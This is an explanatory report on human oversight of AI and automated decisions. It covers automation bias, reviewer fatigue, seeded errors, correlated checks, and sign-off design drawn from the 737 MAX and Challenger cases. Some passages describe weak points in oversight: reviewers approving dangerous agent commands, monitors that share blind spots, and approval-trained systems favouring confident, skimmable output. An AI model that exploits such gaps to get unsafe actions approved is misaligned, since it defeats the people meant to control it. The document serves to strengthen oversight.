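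People sometimes overrule machines, and may do so more readily than they overrule colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second radiologist reviewed an opinion from either an AI system or a human colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the final decision would be right were about twice as high if the AI had made the mistake. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI as first reader (81% against 85%), because the system raised more false alarms. An organisation with good reviewers may therefore still do worse with AI than without it.

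### Recruiters and lenders who resisted the AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre also found resistance in the experiment on recruiters and lenders that the EDPS cites. It ran the experiment in Italy and Germany in 2023 and publicised the findings in January 2025. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the method in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. One group had recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, another had them from a "generic" AI that used both, and a third chose without AI. The applicants were real people who had done sums or repaid money in an earlier stage, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

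The professionals followed neither system closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias.

The advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals working alone favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women. The experimenters had told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. A reviewer can therefore reject many individual recommendations and still pass on part of the system's bias.

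This experiment cannot provide a detection rate, because no single choice was plainly wrong. The discrimination appeared only across many choices, so a reviewer looking at one pair had little chance of seeing it. Each reviewer saw only 12 pairs, with a few euros at stake, so the experiment also did not test the effects of fatigue or the pressure of a real job. But it randomly assigned working professionals to different systems, which makes it good evidence that a human reviewer does not automatically remove a system's bias.

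### A company that doubled its output

Experiments last minutes or hours, so to study how review changes over years, researchers have to use company records, where nobody has planted any faults.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests (proposed code changes) a month to 44. The total number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so the average reviewer's load doubled.

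The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment as before. It seems the company could get its reviewers to approve more pull requests, but not to read more of them closely.

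Developers nevertheless did not later reverse a larger share of changes. Much of the human review may have been preventing few serious faults, or the automated reviewers may have caught them instead. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a fault, and fewer people were now reading the code. The reversal rate also excludes outages, code that becomes hard to maintain, and defects that developers fix in other ways. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but that they cannot rule out slower damage.

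The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on AI tools, so other firms may see smaller changes. Review has also declined in public code from 224 organisations, where *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds about half as many review comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. Changes that showed traces of AI were typically eight percentage points less likely to get a human review. That gap disappears when the analysis weights the changes by contributor, so it may have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how reviewers treat AI-written code.

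### Does overseeing degrade the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which holds that the more a machine does, the less its operator practises the skills needed when it fails. A caseworker who only approves scores gradually forgets how to assess a claim, and a new one may never learn.

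They also describe a feedback loop that can arise when developers use people's approvals to train the next version of a system. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even harder.

Reviewers can lose attention and skill separately, and the evidence for each loss differs. Anthropic's session figures are consistent with reviewers losing attention within hours. To support the claim that people lose skill over months, Mitchell and colleagues rely on studies of people who use AI to do their work, developers' own accounts, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Few of these people were reviewers like the caseworker. A stronger test would track the same reviewers' detection rate for a year. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues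 present it as a possibility and have not observed it in a deployed system.

They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Their reply is that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a long plan. Agents are also changing faster than people can adjust to them. This is a reason to doubt that people will adapt enough, though it does not show that they cannot improve.

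Better explanations and logs help, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, but they may not solve the problem. A tired person may not read them, and a wrong explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, as it did for the clinicians choosing antidepressants. A better screen also doesn't reduce the number of cases waiting for a caseworker.

The last objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. The reply is that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on human approval cannot replace oversight if the people giving approval have stopped paying attention.

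### Measures that support attention

Mitchell and colleagues list measures for developers and deployers. Some, such as separation of duties, concern who does the review. Others are meant to keep the reviewer alert, and the evidence for these is uneven.

The best-tested way to improve review is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which this reduced overreliance, although people preferred and trusted designs that did not require it. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, also found a benefit when the advice was wrong. However, people may become attached to their first answer and reject good advice.

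The reviewer's answer can also influence the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of diagnosis with AI, reports a comparison based on a sample of 58 cases. The AI gave all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it saw them first, and in 3% when it worked independently. A reviewer who wants a second opinion should therefore withhold their own view until the system has answered.

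In the housing office, a caseworker could read the file and record "check" or "no check" before seeing the fraud score. The office would also learn how often the score changes the caseworker's mind. This would take time, so the office might use the method for only some claims. The method does not suit Claude Code's permission prompts, because the user has nothing to judge until the agent proposes a command.

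Another approach is to show reviewers where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI, in which half of ChatGPT's recommendations contained serious errors. Some doctors saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9) than doctors who saw only the recommendations. The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show which one helped. If the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light could make doctors less careful.

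Deployers can also make it easier to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. If the housing office requires a written reason for rejecting a suggestion but not for approving one, it encourages caseworkers to approve.

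*Reviewing in batches* means the agent finishes a logical unit of work and the reviewer then examines all the changes together. This could reduce interruptions and make the purpose of each step clearer. The high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans is consistent with this idea, but Mitchell and colleagues cite no trial that isolates the effect of batching on an agent's reviewers. The contents of a batch also matter, since Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches too, but for unrelated patients whose files they had not opened. Batch review also comes too late to prevent irreversible actions.

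Checking everything may not be the best use of a reviewer's time. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer that the AI handled badly. The workshops did not measure whether this caught more errors, and a reviewer who looks only at borderline grades will miss mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

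The evidence for *breaks and rotation* is mostly indirect. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study suggests that long sessions are a problem, but Anthropic did not test whether a break restores attention. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest moving people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and cite research on monitoring automation that goes back to the 1990s. The housing office could easily test this by planting errors at different times of day and comparing how many reviewers catch before and after a break.

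*Practice without AI* is meant to preserve skill. Caseworkers might assess one day's claims each month without seeing a score. In the mammogram study, the most experienced radiologists were the best at resisting wrong suggestions, which gives some reason to expect a benefit. But they had years of training, and the study does not show that an occasional day of practice would have the same effect. Unassisted days would also let the office compare the caseworkers' decisions with and without the software.

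Seeded errors measure attention, and they might also improve it if reviewers know that some items are tests. Awareness alone is probably not enough, since Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated and still approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Feedback may matter more. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance. With a seeded error, a caseworker can learn the right answer the same day. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a miss could also trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

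Mitchell and colleagues concede that tracking seeded errors, review times and refusal rates is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could turn the data into performance scores. Caseworkers who fear for their jobs would then have a reason to look for the planted claims or refuse anything doubtful, and the measure would stop working. Mitchell and colleagues leave open how to balance these risks. The housing office could tell caseworkers about the tests in advance, agree not to use the results for discipline and report them only by team. But a team average can look acceptable even if one caseworker approves everything, which would leave that caseworker's claimants without effective human review.

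## Whether a person should have to decide

Requiring a person's approval takes time and money, and many reviewers catch few of the faults in what they review. Two arguments support the requirement anyway. One is that people stop some harmful decisions. The other is that anyone seriously affected by a decision is owed a person who can give reasons for it and answer for them. The two arguments can justify different arrangements, because someone who is bad at spotting errors may still be able to answer for a decision.

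### The argument from error detection

The argument has four premises:

1. Some harms escape testing.
2. A person notices some of what the system and its tests miss.
3. A person whose approval is required will look, and can refuse.
4. The harm prevented outweighs the delay and the mistakes that people add.

Some harms escape testing. Testers can try only the cases they have collected or thought of, and circumstances change. If two banks merge, thousands of housing benefit claimants may get new account numbers on the same day, and a system that treats new bank details as a sign of fraud could flag them all.

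But organisations also deploy systems they know are faulty. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes a facial recognition system used by police in Detroit, which the city's police chief said was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that if officials trust a system so little that they want staff to override it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

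Evidence is mixed on whether people notice what a system misses. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. In London, however, police using live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. A reviewer is more likely to catch an error when they have information the system lacks. A caseworker who phones a claimant may learn that the claimant changed banks to leave a joint account with a violent partner, which no payment history would show.

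Whether a person will look at what they are approving, and can refuse it, depends on the conditions for meaningful participation. Anthropic's approval study suggests that being free to refuse is not enough.

People also add mistakes. According to Green, judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of over a hundred studies in which people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. The combination lost accuracy where the AI was better than the people and gained accuracy where it was not. Adding a person may therefore do more harm as systems improve, but a reviewer who makes many small mistakes may still be worth having if they prevent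 one disaster.

A deployer can estimate whether the last premise holds. As before, let *h* be the share of proposals that are faulty, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of sound proposals that the reviewer refuses. If stopping a faulty proposal prevents a loss *L*, refusing a sound one costs *S* and each review costs *c*, then review is worthwhile when:

*hdL* > *c* + (1 − *h*)*fS*

Suppose a needless fraud check costs an honest tenant €600, a wrongly refused check costs the city €200 in undetected fraud, and each review takes eight minutes of a caseworker's time, which costs €5. Caseworkers refuse 1% of sound proposals. If they catch 75% of faulty ones, review pays for itself once about 1.5% of proposals are faulty. If they catch only 14%, as Anthropic's testers did, it pays for itself only once about 8% are faulty. The same office could therefore be right to require approval for a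 crude system but not for an accurate one.

The €600 is the most doubtful of these figures, since a late payment might lead to a bank charge for one tenant and the loss of a home for another. The calculation also treats a wrongly checked tenant as a cost that savings elsewhere can offset, and the tenant may reasonably feel entitled to more than that.

### The argument from answerability

A tenant whose housing benefit stops will want to know why and have a chance to show that the office is wrong. Software can generate an explanation, but nobody can discipline it for a bad one or question it under oath. Somebody at the office therefore has to answer for the decision. In a 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Ali Shah, who leads the responsible AI practice at the consultancy Accenture, calls this central to the "social covenant" between people and the businesses they rely on.

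The argument does not depend on how many errors people detect. If the caseworkers made exactly the same mistakes as the software, removing them would not change any decisions, but the tenant would lose the person who has to explain the decision and can be made to reconsider it.

Someone who cares only about outcomes could reply that tenants need correct payments more than explanations. If software alone made half as many mistakes, many tenants would probably prefer it, but they would still need someone to turn to when it got their own case wrong. A city can pay compensation and a court can rule against it, so one could also argue that the organisation can answer for its software. But the city can give reasons only through its staff, and it needs someone who knows what those reasons were.

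Answerability makes its own demands on the person who signs:

- They must know the reasons when they sign. If they work them out after a complaint, they are defending the decision rather than explaining it.
- They must be able to give reasons that the tenant can dispute. "Your March statement shows a second salary" gives the tenant something to challenge, whereas "your score was 87" does not.
- They must be able to reverse the decision and accept the consequences if it was wrong.

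The lawyer Arthur Sidney, in FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, adds that someone must have the power to suspend the deployment. A caseworker can answer for an individual check but will rarely have that power. The director must answer for using the system at all.

If nobody read the claim, a signature gives the tenant a name to complain to but no reasons for the decision. But a person does not always have to approve a decision in advance to be answerable for it. If the office can quickly undo a decision, it may be enough for a caseworker to examine it when the tenant objects and take responsibility for the result.

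### When the nearest person takes the blame

Holding someone answerable for a failure is unfair if they had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off backup pumps because they thented there was too much water in the system, when the reactor was actually losing it. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also put up with a recurring blockage for weeks and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.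 The operators did make the accident worse, and Elish does not claim they were blameless. Elish's criticism is that people focused on the operators' actions and overlooked the decisions that had made those actions likely.

Something similar happened after Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. Green recounts that the police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed the investigators, and that the detective and commanding officer were disciplined. The investigators could have been more careful, but the chief and the companies had chosen to deploy a system in a largely Black city even though it was known to perform poorly on Black faces.

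Adding a human reviewer can lead people to trust a bad system. In the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast, the researcher Johann Laux says that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. If the reviewer is ineffective, the organisation gains trust it has not earned, and the reviewer gets the blame when something goes wrong.

The moral crumple zone is a good reason to match responsibility to control, but it doesn't justify removing people. Without the caseworkers, a wrongly checked tenant might find nobody to blame. The housing office should hold a caseworker responsible for ignoring a document in the file, but not if the caseworker missed it because the director allowed only thirty seconds per claim. The director should answer for the time limit, and the developer should answer for any fault it concealed in the score.

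### Justify the tool first

Green goes further and argues that oversight rules can do harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. The paper surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Some restrict only fully automated decisions, some stress human discretion, and some demand "meaningful" human input. None of the policies in the last group defines "meaningful", and none of the 41 requires anyone to test before deployment how well people work with the algorithm.

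In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided that they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score if it may not change any sentence. If it may, its quality matters, and the court had listed serious doubts about that quality. Because judges kept their discretion, the court could approve the tool without resolving those doubts.

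Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm before adding human oversight. An agency would first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. Some uses would be banned because they would be unjust even with perfect reviewers. The agency would also have to show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. Developers could start with cheap laboratory tests on members of the public, then test the professionals who would use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

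This puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the system, and it would have helped in Detroit, where the fault was known. It helps less with faults that appear only in use. Green asks agencies to keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm, but someone still has to act on what the monitoring finds. A council can also approve reports as carelessly as a caseworker approves claims. Strict tests could also delay a tool that would have corrected biased human decisions. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its work in other ways.

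The argument for justifying the tool first is therefore strong, although people are still needed later. By that argument, the director's proposal to buy the system should count caseworker review as a safeguard only if the office has evidence that caseworkers catch the relevant faults.

### Can people keep up?

Financial regulators have raised a more practical doubt. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets standards for financial regulators worldwide, thought it more important to retain overall accountability than to keep a human in the loop. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, told a central banking forum that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic". In *Agents of change*,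 Breeden (2026) gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to "refill my fridge". If the customer had to approve every item and payment, they might as well do the shopping themselves.

Regulators still see a role for human approval. In June the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published draft guidance suggesting that a bank's board could prohibit fully automated decisions in critical areas. In the final version, published in October, the FSB called for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and asked firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

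These positions are compatible if people approve fewer but more important actions. But if approval depends on how the agent classifies an action, a payment it wrongly classifies as routine will go through without approval. Firms could avoid this by basing the approval requirement on facts that other software can verify, such as the amount of a payment or whether the recipient is new.

Some would go further and replace the reviewer with an automated check. Software can check every action in seconds at any hour, and in Anthropic's study it caught far more dangerous commands than people did. This is a strong objection to the argument from error detection wherever someone has tested both people and software on realistic faults. It does not weaken the argument from answerability, because an automated check cannot answer to a tenant any more than the system it checks can. A check with a high detection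 rate may also still miss the particular errors the original system makes.

### Two checks with the same blind spot

A second check helps only with faults that get past the first. Suppose 1,000 faulty proposals go through two checks, each of which misses 10% of faults. The first check lets 100 through. If the checks' errors are independent, the second misses 10% of those, so ten faulty proposals, or 1%, take effect. If both checks miss the same faults, the second stops none of the 100, and the share that takes effect is still 10%.

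Most pairs of checks probably fall somewhere in between. If both miss a share *m* of faults and the correlation between their errors is *r*, then:

share missed by both = *m*² + *rm*(1 − *m*)

When *m* is 10% and *r* is 0.5, the two checks together miss 5.5% of faults, so the correlation halves the benefit of the second check.

A mediocre check can be more useful than an excellent one if it is less likely to miss the same faults as the system it checks. Suppose an AI model misses 10% of faults. Adding a second model that catches 90% of faults overall, but only 30% of those the first model misses, would leave 7% undetected. Adding a caseworker who catches just 40% of faults, but whose errors are independent of the first model's, would leave 6%.

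When one AI model checks another, both may well miss the same errors, because they may be copies of the same model, have learned from much of the same data, or read the same misleading document. A deployer who multiplies their miss rates is assuming that their misses are independent, and should test that first. The housing office could run both checks on its 120 seeded claims a year. If each missed about 12, they would have only about one miss in common if the checks were independent, and all 12 if they were identical.

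Buying the second model from another company might reduce the overlap between the two models' errors, but giving it different information may work better. A second model that compares a claim with the tax office's records could catch a bank statement that the first model misread, which it probably couldn't do if it saw only the first model's summary.

Human reviewers can also miss the same problems that a system misses. In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Elish recounts that the Three Mile Island plant had at least two of every safety system. When the main water supply failed, the backup started automatically, but its pipes were blocked because a worker had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. No indicator in the control room showed the valves' position, so the operators missed the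 fault too.

Overlap can also destabilise a whole market. Breeden warns that trading agents that respond alike to the same trigger could make prices swing more violently in a crisis. The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and Germany's Bundesbank on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design cause this herding.

### Where to require a person

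Green proposes sorting decisions by how much discretion they need and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the deciding, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. In the remaining cases people should decide by default, with help from the algorithm only if tests show that it improves their decisions.

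This is a sensible starting point, but it leaves out whether anyone can undo a mistake. A human decision is most likely to earn its cost when a decision is:

- **irreversible**, because a later appeal cannot repair the harm;
- **high-stakes**, because stopping even a few faults prevents a large loss;
- **novel**, because past tests say little about how often the system will be wrong;
- **contested**, because people disagree about what the right decision would be, and those who lose are owed reasons.

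The person must still be able to decide well. Sending a reviewer an irreversible decision with ten seconds to make it satisfies neither argument.

An automated check with human appeal suits frequent, low-stakes decisions that have a clear right answer and that the office can easily reverse. It can also suit decisions that must be made faster than a person can make them, such as freezing a suspicious payment for an hour. Green objects to relying on appeals because they put the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to appeal. An appeal is therefore a weak safeguard for a tenant who cannot pay next week's rent.

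The housing office currently plans to have caseworkers approve every check. It could divide its decisions like this instead:

| Decision | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting the system or lowering the score that triggers a check | The director, after public approval by the council | Affects thousands of claims and is contested |
| Withholding a payment | A caseworker, in advance | A tenant could lose their home before an appeal |
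| Checking a claim of a kind the tests did not cover | A caseworker, in advance | Nobody knows how often the system is wrong |
| Requesting a bank statement while payments continue | Software, with appeal to a caseworker | A mistake is inconvenient but easy to correct |
| Blocking an exact duplicate of a payment | Software, with appeal to a caseworker | The rule is clear and the office can pay the same day |

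The most useful change is to separate the decision to request documents from the decision to withhold payment. If one check in eight involved withholding money or an unfamiliar kind of claim, caseworkers would make 1,500 decisions a year instead of 12,000. At about six a day, they would have more than an hour for each, enough time to phone the tenant. The city would pay some fraudulent claims for a few weeks longer while it waited for documents. It would also need legal advice on whether the automated requests affect tenants enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, and people would still need to oversee the system as a whole.

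The office should not take a small number of appeals as proof that the automated requests are sound. If only one in ten wrongly targeted tenants appeals, 30 successful appeals a year would mean about 300 mistakes. Caseworkers could use some of the time they save to examine a random sample of requests that nobody appealed.

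## How to design a sign-off that can stop a deployment

The housing office's director must approve the fraud system before anyone uses it. That approval protects tenants only if the director can refuse and a refusal keeps the system switched off.

### What counts as a sign-off

A sign-off is an approval that a deployment decision needs before it can take effect. Organisations often use the word for weaker arrangements, in which someone sees or comments on a decision but cannot block it. The simplest way to tell them apart is to check whether the deployment goes ahead if that person does not respond.

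| Arrangement | What the person can do | If they stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | Approve or refuse before the decision takes effect | Nothing takes effect |
| Veto | Stop a decision that would otherwise go ahead | The decision goes ahead |
| Advice | Recommend something to whoever decides | The decision-maker can go ahead anyway |
| Notification | Learn of the decision | The decision goes ahead |
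| After-the-fact review | Examine a decision already in effect, and perhaps reverse it | The decision stands |

If a director is ill, overworked or undecided and doesn't respond, a sign-off rule blocks the deployment, while other arrangements, such as a veto or after-the-fact review, let it go ahead. An approver has only a veto if a request counts as approved after five working days without an answer, even if the form calls it a sign-off. A veto can be the better choice when delay is dangerous, as with an urgent security fix. After-the-fact review suits large numbers of small decisions, but the EDPS warns that staff who check a sample may find a harmful decision too late and may never look at the cases outside the sample.

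Most of the AI Act's article on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*) provides for something closer to a veto than a sign-off. Overseers must be able to override a high-risk system, but its output stands if they do nothing, unless the deployer has added an approval step. Only the article's last paragraph, on biometric identification, requires human approval in advance.

A sign-off also needs something to enforce it. In the EU, a specially trained professional called a Qualified Person must certify every batch of medicine before the manufacturer can sell it. Under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), uncertified batches stay at the factory or travel under quarantine, and companies need safeguards, such as separate storage or a validated computer system, to keep them out of saleable stock. The housing office could similarly have its IT department withhold access to live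 claims until the signatures are on the form. To test this, someone could leave the form unsigned and try to start the system.

### A signatory who knows what they are signing

When a committee approves a system, each member can later say that the others had looked into the risks. Making one named person responsible for the approval removes that excuse, but it does not give that person the knowledge needed to judge the risks.

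Michael Teal, the chief project engineer of Boeing's 737 MAX, signed off on MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' command. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Teal did not know that MCAS relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He also did not know that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to it in a simulator and had found the result "catastrophic". MCAS contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Teal told the committee's staff that no engineers reported directly to him.

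American law holds executives responsible for how they are informed about their company's finances. Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company must certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially false statement. They also take responsibility for the internal controls that supply the figures, confirm that they have evaluated those controls, and tell the auditors about serious weaknesses. Under section 906, an executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison.

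The qualification "to their knowledge" still lets signatories plead ignorance. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the Act, after his lawyers argued that subordinates had hidden the fraud from him.

The housing director could likewise answer for how evidence reaches the director, as well as for the decision. But executives certify accounts for a period that has ended, using established accounting standards, and an outside auditor checks the annual figures. The director is approving something that hasn't happened yet, with far less settled standards. A signed statement that the system "is safe" would therefore promise too much. A better statement would name the system's version, its permitted use, the tests it passed and the date the approval expires.

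No signatory can check everything personally. The European Commission lets a Qualified Person delegate 21 tasks, such as making sure that suppliers have been audited and records completed. Three duties remain personal: ensuring that the manufacturer's licence allows the certification, that the company has met any extra national requirements, and that the certification is in the register. The Qualified Person must also know the relevant manufacturing steps in detail and have ongoing reason to rely on other people's work. A director who relies on a test report could meet a similar standard by examining some of the tested claims.

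### Separation of duties

*Separation of duties* means that whoever proposes or profits from an action may not approve it. The Senate Commerce Committee describes an engineer, Mr Kucera, who had to test engines on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and also prepare those engines to pass. He said this "would cross a line that should not be crossed".

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work, because they know the product and the agency has few staff. Boeing had about 1,500 of these delegates, roughly 35 for each employee in the FAA office that oversaw them. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

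That month, Boeing surveyed its delegates, and more than 520 took part. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's chief executive pointed out that 97% understood how to report such pressure, but that knowledge does little to help delegates who are afraid to use it.

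At least four delegates prepared, reviewed or received documents that mentioned the ten-second test result. The committee's staff found no sign that any of them told the FAA. No rule specifically required them to, so pressure may not explain their silence. The reporting line may also have mattered, because delegates had once dealt directly with an FAA contact, but under the newer system Boeing's managers stood between them and the agency's experts.

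Under the AI Act, the developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems will also assess their own compliance, so the same conflict of interest can arise. A signatory can be independent without coming from outside the organisation, and an outsider may know too little about the system to judge it. Qualified Persons also act for the manufacturer or importer, but the law defines their duties and inspectors can examine their register. At a minimum, a signatory's pay and promotion should not depend on the launch. Boeing gave Teal company shares after the MAX's first flight, partly for helping to keep the programme on schedule. The person who signs off an AI system also needs a direct route to someone outside the project, because a deployer may have no equivalent of the FAA to take over a doubtful case.

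### Two-person approval

Article 14(5) of the AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a list of names. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. One careless or dishonest person therefore cannot approve a match alone.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, although a wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35* sets out that police generally need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority to identify people in public spaces in real time. But this authorisation covers the use of the system and does not require anyone to verify an individual match.

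"Separately" is also open to interpretation. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. The article does not say whether the second person may see the first one's answer. The EDPS distinguishes between approval in sequence, where the second person reviews the first one's decision, and approval in parallel, where neither knows what the other decided. Approval in sequence lets the second person examine the first one's reasons, but it also makes it easy to agree.

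Two approvers can be worse than one if each relies on the other. Suppose a caseworker working alone catches 75% of faulty proposals. If two such caseworkers must both approve and their errors are independent, they catch about 94%. But if each relaxes and catches only 40%, together they catch 64%, which is less than one caseworker working alone. Two approvers also refuse sound proposals more often, because either can block one. Two-person approval therefore suits a few important decisions better than 50 routine ones a day.

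### Criteria fixed before the results

If the people who want a system choose the pass mark after seeing the results, they can nearly always find one that it meets. A useless system tested on 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of looking good by luck, has a 64% chance of looking good on at least one. Writing down the measures and pass marks beforehand prevents this.

It also matters who can waive the conditions for a sign-off. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members, because a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. The rubber seals in these joints, called O-rings, had been damaged on earlier flights. In 1985 the NASA manager in charge of the boosters imposed a constraint on further launches because of a damaged seal, then waived it six times in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger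 Accident found that the senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The certification papers were several inches thick but did not mention the O-ring problems. The commission concluded that by then NASA and its contractor were treating the faulty joint as an acceptable flight risk.

A project manager should not be able to waive a criterion that is blocking their project. If someone else waives it, the waiver should appear on the first page that the final signatory reads.

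### Refusal as the default, and a record of dissent

On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the night would be far colder than any conditions they had data for. The company recommended in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C), and the forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). That evening, after a teleconference with NASA, Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation, although engineers still objected.

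Roger Boisjoly, one of them, recalls in an account published by the Online Ethics Center that NASA accepted the new recommendation without probing discussion and asked for a signed copy. The Center's commentary argues that NASA had placed the burden of proof on those who thought the launch was risky. A NASA manager asked whether anyone had anything to add, but Boisjoly was so upset that he does not remember the question. Silence at the end of a meeting is therefore poor evidence that everyone agrees.

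If refusal had been the default, Thiokol's managers would have had to show that the seals would work at 26°F, a temperature for which they had no data, and the engineers would not have had to prove that the seals would fail. This rule also delays good systems when evidence is scarce. An organisation can reduce these delays by asking for less evidence when a decision is easy to reverse.

Written reasons and recorded dissent are also meant to get bad news past middle managers. A NASA project manager decided not to pass Thiokol's concerns to the officials above him. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched had they known all the facts. The Commission was judging in hindsight, but decision-makers can't consider an objection they never hear. The final signatory should therefore receive objections in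 the dissenters' own words and answer them in writing.

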